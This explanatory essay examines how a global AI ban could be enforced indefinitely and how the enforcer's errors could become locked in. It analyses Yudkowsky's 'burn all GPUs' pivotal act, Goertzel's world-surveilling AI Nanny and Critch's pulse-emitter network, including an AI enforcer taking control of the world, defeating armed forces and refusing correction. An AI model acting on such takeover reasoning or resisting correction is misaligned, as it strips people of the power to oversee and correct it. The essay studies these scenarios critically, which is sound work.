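# Indefinite enforcement of a global AI ban, and how the enforcer's errors could become permanent

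## Why an AI ban has to be kept up, and how errors get corrected

A global AI ban would prohibit developing artificial intelligence beyond some level of capability. Most people who propose one want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. They fear that such a system would pursue goals its makers never intended and that nobody could stop it. A ban would last only as long as someone enforced it, so the enforcer (a state, an international body or conceivably an AI system) would have to detect and stop breaches for as long as the danger lasted, which could be decades or more. If the enforcer had the wrong instructions or judged cases badly, its mistakes would also last unless someone could correct them.

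No global AI ban exists, and none is close. In September 2026 two US lawmakers, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, introduced bills that would ban superintelligence within the United States. Neither had become law by November, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Sanders plans to revive the legislation when a new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. An international ban looks even further off. President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders on November 19 that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Still, proposals for a worldwide ban are detailed enough to examine. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US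 nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a complete draft treaty in late 2025.

### Why enforcement has no natural end

If a coalition of states destroyed every advanced AI chip tomorrow, factories could make more. People would still know how to train large models, and the published research would remain on many hard drives. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, considered an extreme version, in which electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions wreck all unshielded electronics. They thought that mass starvation could follow unless society had prepared for it. They judged that even this would probably stop AI only temporarily, since a civilization that rebuilt its industry could build AI again.

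Better methods also weaken a ban, but less visibly. Many proposals cap training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (abbreviated FLOP) used to train a model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that such a cap would not pause progress even if it were below the level developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same computation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in the MIRI treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect the same. They would therefore restrict some research as well as computation, in a halt that they think could last decades. The US House bill would instead have the head of a new federal department adjust its threshold of 10²⁵ operations every year. Either way, the enforcer has to keep revising the restrictions, and each revision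 could introduce a new mistake or correct an old one.

The enforcer would also need a great deal of power. Turchin and colleagues compared a possible UN agency for AI with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and concluded that the AI agency would need much tighter and swifter control. They called it "functionally equivalent to a world government designed specifically to contain AI", and thought it would need authority to use force, including cyber weapons and possibly nuclear ones. Scher and colleagues instead rely mostly on inspections, export controls and sanctions, and would disrupt AI projects only when needed. Under either design, an enforcer strong enough to stop a determined state could also do serious damage by mistake.

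### Three kinds of error

In a specification error, the enforcer has the wrong goal or rule. For example, a treaty might ban "large networks" on the theory that danger grows with size, when the real danger comes from thousands of small programs working together. Inspectors could do their job perfectly, find no large networks, and report full compliance while the danger keeps growing.

A scope error occurs when a rule has the right aim but covers too much or too little. For example, a ban on any program that outperforms trained professionals at a demanding mental task would stop the systems its drafters had in mind, but also hospital software that finds tumors on scans earlier than radiologists do. Two descriptions of the US bill show how easily the boundary shifts. Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts as superintelligence any AI that can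 "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The Standard describes the bill's definition as AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. A system that equals people at many tasks but beats them at few would meet the summary's definition but not the newspaper's. Read literally, the summary might already cover some general-purpose chatbots.

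A judgment error occurs when the rule is right but the enforcer misreads the facts of a case. For example, an analyst might notice that a warehouse draws as much electricity as a small town, conclude that someone is training a forbidden model inside, and order a raid, when the building actually houses a climate simulation laboratory. Inspectors can also make the opposite error, believing a cover story and leaving alone a laboratory that is breaking the ban.

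Specification and scope errors overlap, and some badly drawn rules could be called either. The distinction is still useful because the errors differ in who complains about them. The raided laboratory and the hospital will protest at once. A rule that misses the danger altogether has no obvious victim until the danger arrives, so it can stand for years without any visible failure. Complaints are also weak evidence on their own, because an enforcer would hear much the same arguments from people who were right and from people who merely stood to gain. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet any conditions for loosening a ban, regardless of the purpose behind those conditions. An actor with the opposite interest might spend resources to keep the ban in place after safe development had become possible.

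### Four routes of correction

An institution's errors ordinarily end in one of four ways: the institution corrects itself, its overseers amend its mandate, a rival or successor replaces it, or it collapses or reaches the end of its term.

Self-correction works best on judgment errors. An inspectorate that raids the wrong building can look at what it found, compensate the owners and change how it interprets electricity bills. Self-correction works worst on specification errors, because an enforcer with the wrong goal measures its success by that goal. For example, the inspectors who hunt for large networks would pass every internal audit.

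Amendment leaves the decision to others, such as a legislature, a council of states, or the people who operate an AI system. If the enforcer is an AI, amendment depends on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let its operators correct it or switch it off. If the enforcer is a treaty body, amendment depends on who has to agree. Scher and colleagues would start with an executive council of just the US and China, partly because an agreement is easier to modify when few parties have to consent. The default rules of international law are much stricter. Finke cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), under which a treaty with no exit clause generally binds its members until all of them consent to end it, so one state that profited from a ban could keep the others bound by it. The convention does allow withdrawal after a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee.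 The example Finke considers likeliest is a non-member state gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. Members could therefore withdraw most easily when the ban was failing, and would find it much harder if they had merely come to think the ban was a mistake.

Many regimes that nobody inside could or would reform have ended by being replaced. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, Forethought, 2023) lists foreign intervention among the main reasons governments have failed to last. One of its examples is a technology ban of sorts. According to Jared Diamond, Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and the government rearmed, presumably for fear of fighting better-equipped foreigners. A rival can also prompt correction just by being visible. The paper cites the economist Bryan Caplan,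 who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see other societies where people were richer and happier.

A sunset clause ends a measure on a set date unless its members renew it, so the burden falls on those who want to continue, and no one has to admit an error for the measure to end. Finke likes this simplicity, since nobody can dispute that a date has passed, but sees two drawbacks: developers who expect no renewal will use the last years to prepare, and lobbyists will try to influence the vote. Finke recommends combining expiry with amendment. The agreement would run for a fixed period, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for safe development, and members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Earlier treaties offer little help in writing those conditions. None of the treaties Finke surveys, from the Washington Naval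 Treaty to the Paris Agreement, sets criteria for ending the whole agreement because it has achieved its purpose. They mostly regulate how a dissatisfied member may leave.

Collapse is a crude form of expiry because it ends both the enforcer's error and the ban's protection. With AI, this may happen after years in which the methods for building dangerous systems have improved.

### How a ban removes the successor

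If the enforcer of an AI ban is itself an AI system, the ban could prevent anyone from replacing it with a better one. Most prohibitions don't have this problem. A ban on chemical weapons, for example, doesn't stop anyone from building a better inspectorate. But an AI enforcer's successor that understood the danger better, or read ambiguous evidence more accurately, would probably be a more capable AI, or would at least come out of research that the ban prohibits. The existing enforcer would be right, under its own rule, to stop it, so the more faithfully it enforced the ban, the harder its own errors would be to challenge.

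The argument is weaker when people enforce the ban. Voters can still elect another government, and states can still sign a better treaty, without a single new AI model. But a worldwide ban would make errors harder to correct, because there would be no outside power to force a change, as the American fleet did in Japan, and no neighboring society whose experience with advanced AI would show members what they were missing. An enforcer with its own monitoring systems and a monopoly on the strongest permitted AI would also have an advantage over political rivals that ordinary inspectorates lack. Forethought's list of what a dominant institution would have to prevent in order to survive includes the rise of any competitor of similar economic or military strength. An AI ban would give an enforcer a legitimate reason to do part of that.

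Drafters could reopen the route to a successor by writing an exception that lets one supervised project build it. But somebody has to decide when the project may start and who runs it, and if the enforcer decides, its errors carry over into the choice. Every state would also want the exception for itself. Scher and colleagues intend their halt to end once researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, so the disagreement is less about whether a successor should ever be built than about who could tell when that condition is met.

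A ban may also stop the research that would reveal its errors. Now suppose that some designs banned by the treaty against large networks are perfectly safe. The direct way to find out is to train one and study it, which the treaty forbids. People can learn from the accidents or near misses that an overly loose rule tends to produce, if they survive them, but an overly strict rule produces no such events, so the enforcer will find it hard to tell from a successful one.

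How serious this is depends on whether people can learn about dangerous systems from harmless ones. There is some reason to hope they can. The MIRI draft keeps today's AI in use and aims its research restrictions narrowly at work that leads toward superintelligence or undermines verification. Finke describes a 2023 proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to extract the algorithm from a trained network and then prove mathematically that it meets safety requirements. If that worked, researchers could test a good deal of safety theory on existing models. However, Scher and colleagues think that far harder problems of alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend) are likely to appear only at advanced levels of capability, where humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, the case for the ban is at its strongest but also hardest to check.

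### Long-lasting errors and permanent ones

A ban that wrongly held back medical software for thirty years would do great harm, but a ban that could never end would be a different kind of loss. Entrenchment is the process by which an error becomes very hard or impossible to correct. Writers on the long-term future call the end state lock-in, though they disagree about what the word should mean. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, writes that lock-in fixes key things about society indefinitely, "plausibly for billions of years", whereas in a dynamic society they change over decades, centuries or millennia. By that measure, a ban that lasted two hundred years and then ended would not be lock-in.

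In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) uses lock-in to explain existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Losing that potential, he writes, "means getting locked into a bad set of futures", which can be a world without humans, a civilization that has collapsed beyond recovery, or one that survives in a terrible form. By lock-in, he means that key aspects of civilization's future become "almost impossible to change".

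Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote that definition and reject it, because it depends on whose ability to make changes one counts. An AI enforcer might be able to lift the ban at any moment but be designed never to want to. Change is easy if the enforcer counts as someone with a choice, and almost impossible if it counts as part of the system that enforces the ban. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) raises the same difficulty with human rulers who could change a society but never do.

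Their definition uses uncertainty instead. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial probability. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who knows far more than we do and has watched millions of similar civilizations. Under this definition, an AI enforcer that will never want to lift the ban locks it in, even if the enforcer could lift it in principle.

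Because the observer is better informed than anyone alive, people could pass the point of lock-in without noticing, for instance by renewing an enforcer's mandate for what looked like another ordinary term. An error can also outlive the ban that caused it. MacAskill gives the example of either the US or China becoming the dominant world power after superintelligence arrives. Either government might change a great deal over time, yet which country became dominant could still shape everything that came later. In the same way, a ban that ended on schedule might leave the state that had run it permanently in charge.

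The definition's defenders concede that it has weaknesses. MacAskill notes that it sets no threshold for "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" reduction in it, so lock-in differs only in degree from other lasting effects of early choices. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that it treats a rash decision to freeze society the same as the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains willing to change its mind, and this difference is most of what matters for an AI ban. They suggest that an institution might well be stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A ban of that sort could last for centuries without entrenching its errors, provided the votes were real and the voters could find out what they were losing under it.

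### Eight cases

Eight cases show the four routes open, narrowed or shut. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has used the example of an AI that destroys the world's AI chips, which is the plainest test of whether one drastic act can replace lasting enforcement. Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny", an AI guardian with a 200-year term, shows how much protection an end date gives. Under Nick Bostrom's worldwide surveillance against forbidden technology, people stay in charge but must watch everyone. An institution run by AI for a fixed purpose is the extreme case, because AI could preserve its founders' goal far more exactly than human heirs would. The off-switch game is a small mathematical model that allows an exact answer to when a machine accepts correction. MIRI's draft treaty has written limits, voting arrangements and conditions for ending the halt, which a reader can check clause by clause.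 The disarmament of Iraq, which the UN Security Council ordered in 1991 after the Gulf War, was a real prohibition with inspectors, and it ended in 2003 in a war over weapons that Iraq no longer had. The US order that took Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 is the only case in which a government acted against an AI system that people were already using.

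## Yudkowsky's example of destroying the world's AI chips

A pivotal act is a single drastic action, usually one that requires powerful AI, meant to stop anyone from building AI that destroys the world. Researchers at first called any event pivotal if it would make a large difference a billion years later, including an AI takeover, but by late 2021 most used the word only for good events. Eliezer Yudkowsky's usual example is "burn all GPUs", in which someone uses an advanced AI to destroy every graphics processing unit, the kind of chip on which developers train most large models. Destroying the chips once would not remove the need for inspectors, and Yudkowsky's own fuller version of the example includes a permanent enforcer.

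### Why he chose the example

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can handle the full range of human mental work) will kill everyone. Because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He argues that an agreement among developers to hold back would only postpone the date, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. Building a weak, harmless system wouldn't help either, because somebody else would build a strong one some months later. Yudkowsky concludes that while only one or a few developers have AGI, one of them must use it for a "pivotal act", a task large enough to stop all the rest.

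Yudkowsky doesn't propose burning the chips. Nanomachines would have to hunt for GPUs all over the planet's surface without hurting anyone, and he considers that needlessly hard to align. He calls the example a mild overestimate of the power an AI would need. He also wanted an example he could truthfully disown, because he thinks the public is unwilling to discuss any act that would work. He mainly uses it to test alignment proposals. If someone claims to have a safe way of controlling AI, he asks whether it would work on a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He thinks most clever-sounding proposals fail because the system they describe is either too weak to do this or too powerful for the proposed method to control.

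The argument rests on his claim that no weak pivotal act exists, meaning that no task a passively safe AI could do would stop everyone else. His evidence is that people have looked for one and found none. That is suggestive, but it is little evidence about what states could do together without any advanced AI, such as adopting the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose.

### The version with an unlock

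When someone suggested launching a nuclear weapon at every chip factory on Earth, Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't call it pivotal. A generation later, people would have rebuilt the factories, or algorithms would have improved until the old chips were enough, and the world would be in much the same position. He said nanomachines would count if they melted all the GPU farms and prevented anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. That would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock".

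In another version, Yudkowsky set the limit at four GPUs per cluster. He also said the act would have to succeed even if governments and interest groups tried to shut the project down, build new factories, or hide clusters from whatever had destroyed the old ones.

In the fuller example, the machines burn the existing chips and then keep enforcing a ban on large clusters. The unlock provides a way to correct errors.

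### How quickly the chips would come back

A short calculation shows why Yudkowsky needs the machines to stay. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips, measured by computing power, is S today and doubles every D months. Ignoring chips that wear out, the factories must add S × (2^(t/D) − 1) over the next t months. If someone destroys every chip today, but the factories survive and keep to the same schedule, that output will be the world's entire stock after t months. It equals S when t = D, so the stock returns to today's level after exactly one doubling time.

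Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reported in its *Data Insights* series on October 29, 2026, that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This was down from roughly sixfold in 2023 and meant a doubling time of nine months. At that pace, the world would have its lost stock back by the following summer.

| Months after the destruction | Stock if nothing had happened | Stock after the destruction |
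|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 |
| 18 | 4 | 3 |
| 27 | 8 | 7 |
| 36 | 16 | 15 |

After three years, the world would have about 6 percent less computing power than if the chips had not been destroyed. A developer waiting for the world to have ten times today's computing power would have to wait about five weeks longer.

The nine-month figure is for new sales, but the calculation depends on the growth of the whole stock. The two grow at the same rate over a long steady run, but sales grew much faster in 2023, so the result needs a second check. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so two-thirds of the chips in use at the end of that year were new. If sales in the next year were 2.5 times as large, the factories would match the old stock in a little over eight months. Even if they kept producing at today's rate, they would need only about 13 months.

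The data leave some room for error. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges for most of its estimates, typically extending from the middle value by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It also counts chips on delivery, though buyers may take a while to install them. If the fire also destroyed the buildings and power equipment around the chips, the owners would have to replace those too, but none of these factors would extend the nine months to nine years.

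Destroying the chip factories would cause a much longer delay. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. The most demanding step depends on a lithography machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a web page accompanying a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, estimates that replicating this supply chain would probably take over a decade, even for technologically advanced countries.

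That estimate concerns a country that copies a supply chain while the original still exists, so it is only a rough guide to rebuilding after destruction. Rebuilding could be faster, since many of the engineers and documents would survive, or slower, because nobody could sell the builders a working lithography machine. Even with every supplier in business, a single plant takes years. TSMC started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Under a gloomier estimate, losing Taiwan's chip industry alone would reduce world output to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

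Yudkowsky doubts that such a delay would leave the world obviously better off. One of his critics answered that if AI would otherwise kill everyone within six months to two years, a ten-year delay would give researchers five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. The critic has a point if researchers use the time well. But algorithms would keep improving during that decade, so the first rebuilt chips would be more dangerous than the ones destroyed. A halt that lasted beyond the rebuilding would need an enforcer either way, and the factories only determine how soon enforcement would have to start.

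### What the machines would have to decide

Limiting the enforcer's rule to GPUs would be a large scope error, because much of the world's AI runs on other kinds of chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, accounted for over 60 percent of AI computing power in early 2026, and Google and Amazon, which design their own specialized chips, supplied much of the rest. Machines that melted only GPUs would leave Google's data centers almost intact.

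Counting chips has a similar problem. Epoch AI measures computing power against Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. By that measure, one of Google's TPUv7 chips equals about 2.3 H100s, while the H20, a reduced model that Nvidia made for China, works out to about 0.15 from Epoch's figures. A limit of four chips would allow either four H20s or four TPUv7s, which have about 15 times the computing power.

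Defining the forbidden object by what it can do creates other problems. One participant in the debate over Yudkowsky's example asked whether the machines should destroy anything that performs more than 10¹⁵ operations a second, then had to exempt human beings because some estimates put the brain's computing power near that figure. Others pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the same work as AI chips. People can also link thousands of home computers over the internet, as volunteers did for years to search radio signals for alien life, and no single machine in such a network looks suspicious.

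Engineers could also try to design around any definition of an AI chip. Critics of the example expected chip designers to work out which features the nanomachines looked for and then build an AI chip without them. Something similar has already happened with a much weaker enforcer, the US government. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by replacing the A100 with the A800, which performed as many operations but had a slower connection. Epoch estimates that Nvidia sold about 28,000 A800s in the last three months of 2022, the quarter in which the rule took effect. The US widened the rule a year later, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. Smugglers have also evaded the restrictions. Epoch analyzed trade data and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports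 from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

American officials could correct their mistake because they saw the A800 on sale and had the authority to rewrite the rule. A swarm of machines with a fixed definition would enforce the 2022 version forever. If its designers let it revise the definition, nobody could know beforehand what it would forbid after thirty revisions, and it might end up melting phones. Defenders of the example replied that a team able to release such machines could also make further moves as people adapted. That is probably true, but the team would then have to keep watching the chip industry and updating the ban for as long as the ban lasted.

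Even with a good definition, an enforcer could make errors of judgment. Telling a weather center from a hidden AI laboratory takes some understanding of what people are doing and why they might lie about it. Yet one defender hoped to keep the AI safe by limiting it to narrow physics and engineering problems and giving it no model of human beings. Such an enforcer would be less likely to manipulate anyone, but it could not judge intentions, so it would destroy the weather center's chips along with the laboratory's.

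Critics doubted that this restraint was possible. They argued that governments would send commandos or missiles against the team, and that the AI could hardly defend the project without predicting what people would do. One proposed variant avoids this problem by using human judgment. The AI would help build fast-running digital copies of human brains, and thousands of copies of excellent thinkers would monitor AI projects around the world, intervening only where they saw danger. The copies could tell a weather center from an AI laboratory. But they would have to be trustworthy for as long as they ran, and voters could not replace them.

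The enforcer would also be an early model. Part of the case for burning GPUs is that an AI built for that task should be easier to align than a general guardian of humanity, and the same defender expected the first aligned systems to be "very precariously aligned", barely able to perform a few tasks safely. *AGI Ruin* adds that people could not practice, since nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs without the rest of the world noticing. So systems from the first, least experienced stage of alignment research would enforce the ban, and the ban would prevent anyone from building the second generation.

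### Who holds the unlock

If the machines are wrongly destroying hospital computers, the holder of a simple unlock can either let the destruction continue or end the ban for everyone, including the people it was meant to stop. The power to edit the rule would let the holder fix such errors, but also point the machines at other targets. Yudkowsky thought it would probably not be much harder to tell the nanomachines to melt other things, or to threaten convincingly to do so. The holder would therefore control both the most powerful weapon in the world and when AI development may resume.

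Yudkowsky's phrase doesn't specify who this would be. One questioner expected the nearest government to arrest the team as soon as the chips melted, seize the AI and use it for its own purposes. Yudkowsky agreed that he couldn't see how the situation would come about in anything like the present world, even if someone solved the alignment problem. The easiest case he could imagine was Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, forming an isolated team or making an emergency pact with Singapore. The questioner thought a small state would be a bad place for the project because larger powers would be tempted to take the AI, and Singapore would face enormous legal and diplomatic pressure for destroying so much of other people's property. Someone else pointed out that countries might hesitate to threaten Singapore if its partner could find and melt any objects it chose.

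Suppose the team survives and keeps the unlock, and ten years later its last member dies. If only that person could give the order, the machines would accidentally make the ban permanent, along with whatever errors they had. Sharing the power helps only up to a point. If any k of n holders can unlock together, the ban becomes permanent once n − k + 1 holders have died without successors, and an attacker who captures k of them controls it. These two numbers always add up to n + 1. With nine holders and a threshold of five, it takes five deaths to lose the unlock and five captures to steal it. Lowering the threshold to two raises the number of deaths to eight but reduces the number of captures to two. To raise both numbers, the designers would have to add holders, and then more people would have to agree before anyone could correct an error.

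The holders could pass their places on to successors, as members of institutions usually do, but if they appoint the successors themselves, they might choose people who agree with them. A sunset clause would let the ban lapse if all the holders died, but an opponent could then end the ban by killing or detaining them and waiting. All of these arrangements assume that the machines will obey the order when it comes, an assumption that the off-switch game examines mathematically.

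### Would the team have to rule the world?

Some critics thought the idea depended on a takeover its supporters had not admitted to. One argued that after the chips melted, every government would regard the team as an enemy. Unless the team could defend itself, governments would destroy it, rebuild the chip factories, and resume the race in a more hostile mood. So the team's AI would have to be able to defeat all the world's armed forces. And if the team wanted society to keep functioning, it would have to become the government or bring the existing governments under its influence. The critic thought an AI that could do all this safely would hardly be easier to build than a fully aligned one.

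The replies only partly answered the objection. One suggested that the AI might persuade the public instead of fighting, which the critic considered another way of becoming the government. Another proposed nanomachines that would be extremely hard to eradicate but would do almost nothing except destroy GPUs. The critic expected people to find ways around the machines' definition of a GPU. Someone else thought the whole world might simply give way to an overwhelming display of force, at least for ten years or so, and noted that world powers have sometimes been surprisingly passive. He admitted he would feel much better about a plan that didn't depend on this. No one offered more than intuition about how governments would behave, so the exchange doesn't settle whether a team could avoid governing, but it does show how much a single act would have to include for its effects to last.

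Otto Barten, founder of the Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, objects that destroying the chips implies suppressing humanity indefinitely. He would rather have governments regulate AI hardware and data worldwide. His alternative wouldn't shorten the ban, but legislatures and courts could change it, and the people living under it could debate it beforehand.

Defenders of pivotal acts answer that nobody intends the suppression to be permanent. They see the act as a way to end the immediate danger, after which humanity could take twenty years, or a hundred, to discuss what to do next and whether the act had been justified. The disagreement is over how far to trust the mechanism for lifting the ban. If humanity as a whole could lift it, the ban would be a pause, but if only the team could, everyone else would be discussing a decision they had no power to make.

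### Critch's alternative and Yudkowsky's reply

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks a plan to destroy the world's AI chips would do harm before anyone carried it out. In his view, a company that plans to impose its will on every other AI project will frighten its rivals and other institutions while it prepares, and so increase the danger it hopes to remove. He argues that critics who consider only the consequences of the act overlook this effect. He would rather reach a pivotal outcome gradually, through a process that many institutions and states share. AI companies would show influential outsiders capabilities the outsiders had doubted were possible, and these outsiders would help bring in regulation. Humanity would also develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse without a nuclear explosion. Critch imagined using them against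 an AI that had escaped onto the internet, or against a nation that was developing AGI unsafely.

His later "AI immune system" goes further. It would make the internet much more secure and use a distributed network of pulse emitters to physically shut down any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI.

Yudkowsky replied by asking who would be in charge. He asked how the "world global dictatorship" running the emitters would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He also asked whether it would kill political leaders who opposed the plan, who would control the drones that did so, and whether anyone could be sure that the dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and he thought Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vague. As for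 the emergency devices, he told Critch to start by getting a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses or other pathogens more dangerous, because he thought that should be vastly simpler.

The questions are fair, because an emitter that can disable a rogue nation's data center can also disable a hospital or a rival's power grid. The network would also act on how things appear, so it would be prone to errors of judgment. Yudkowsky is less convincing when he assumes that one dictatorship must run all of it. Several states could each control the emitters on their own territory under common rules, much as they control their own police. A false alarm in one country would then not shut down computers everywhere, and its neighbors could learn from the mistake. But a state could protect a forbidden project by leaving its emitters switched off. The others would then have to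 accept the breach or use force across a border, and at that point they would need the common authority that Yudkowsky was asking about.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, defended the single act. He believed that a project aiming to act alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even allowing for the hostility Critch described, and he faulted Critch for listing the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them to the difficulty of getting the major governments to act together. Neither gave an estimate the other could check. Wentworth's comparison only concerns the chance of stopping dangerous AI in the first place. A group that succeeded alone would have nobody outside it with the power to correct its errors, whereas a slower coalition would at least have members who could object.

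## Goertzel's "AI Nanny" with a 200-year term

In Yudkowsky's example, the ban ends when somebody uses the unlock, and he never settled who that would be. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an enforcer that would end the ban itself. His *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) describes an AI somewhat more intelligent than people that would watch the whole world, stop anyone from building something more powerful, and give up control within 200 years. The name comes from human nannies, who look after children while they grow up and then leave.

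Goertzel expected a Singularity, a burst of technological change driven by machines far more intelligent than people, and thought nobody yet knew how to make it go well. The Nanny would give humanity time to learn how. He didn't much like the idea. He called himself a rebel who hates bosses, and compared the Nanny to government, which he found offensive but necessary.

### What the Nanny would do

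The Nanny would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems online and in the physical world, and it would control a huge number of robots, along with links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems in people's homes. It would choose whatever actions it calculated would best achieve a fixed list of goals. Goertzel suggested seven:

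- a strong inhibition against changing its own goals
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence
- a mandate to give up its power, within 200 years, to an AI more intelligent than itself
- a mandate to help end disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful things such as food, water and housing
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals
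- a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand
- a mandate to stay open-minded when intelligent, thoughtful people suggest that it may be misinterpreting its goals

Goertzel presented the list as a simplified sketch, so it would be unfair to criticize only its wording. But most of the conflicts between these goals would remain even with better wording.

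Goertzel called the system "mildly superhuman", but its intelligence would exceed ours by as much as ours exceeds an ape's, so it would count as superintelligence under most proposed bans. The ban would therefore have to start with an exemption for the system that enforces it on everyone else.

### Goertzel's five premises

Goertzel's argument for an AI Nanny has four premises, which he considered likely but not certain. The first is that people cannot realistically halt the exponential advance of technology. If the US stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, he expected China and Russia to see an opportunity rather than follow its example. The second is that technology lets individuals and small groups do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. He gave the example of a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training teaming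 up with terrorists. The third is that people will become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and prevent disasters. The fourth is that a Nanny would be much easier to build than a technology that could be relied on to bring about a good Singularity.

The last premise is a value judgment. Goertzel considered a permanent or very long constraint on new technology undesirable, so he gave the Nanny a time limit. He didn't say how long is too long, and he called the 200-year figure somewhat arbitrary.

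Goertzel's later article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) considered both a Nanny that delays the Singularity until people understand it better and one that prevents it "eternally". It responded to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had suggested that if no Singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people or human-level AIs have chosen not to pursue it. An eternal Nanny would be one way to make that choice, but it would violate Goertzel's own premise about permanent constraints.

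The premises are hardest to reconcile with how the Nanny would come to power. Goertzel accepted that it would need something like a world government. Either one party would install the Nanny without asking permission, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do today. But governments that trusted each other enough to put an AI in charge of the world could probably also agree on a treaty against dangerous AI.

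Goertzel could reply that a treaty would give governments the authority to monitor everyone but not the ability. This argument is serious in the case of engineered viruses, which a small laboratory might make, and it has led Nick Bostrom to consider surveillance on a similar scale run by people instead of an AI. It is weaker in the case of the most advanced AI, because inspectors could track the scarce chips that developers need.

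### Would a safe Nanny be easier to build?

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked at the institute that later became MIRI, disputed that a Nanny would be much easier to build than a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for a vastly superhuman AI that would keep goals favorable to humanity even while it improved itself. They argued that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a Friendly AI, according to *Nanny AI*, an entry by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg on the wiki of the online forum LessWrong.

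The seven goals give some support to this objection. To end involuntary death, the Nanny would have to know whether a dying patient who refuses treatment has made a free choice. To avoid acts that most people would oppose, it would have to predict what billions of people would think of a plan they had never heard of. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for controlling AI, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) similarly wrote that the Nanny's goals would have to be precise enough to stop other AIs from taking control without harming human interests. They found it unclear how much easier this would be than writing goals for an AI that acts freely. They thought the proposal had promise but weren't sure anyone could make it work.

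Goertzel had already answered a stronger version of the objection, that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving AI that stayed friendly. He found this implausible because nobody knows how to keep an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself into something much more intelligent. By comparison, he considered the Nanny "merely" a very large and difficult engineering project.

Muehlhauser and Salamon can grant all of that, because a Nanny could avoid the problem of radical self-modification and still need a nearly complete account of what people value. *FAI-complete*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, applies the term to AI systems of limited scope that would have to meet the standard of a Friendly AI to be safe. It adds that this doesn't make a fully free Friendly AI any easier to build than the limited systems. So Goertzel could be right that the Nanny is the easier project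 even if his critics are right that it isn't easy enough to be worth doing first. For example, if the two projects shared nine-tenths of the work, a team that built the Nanny would have little left to do to build the Friendly AI that the Nanny was supposed to buy time for.

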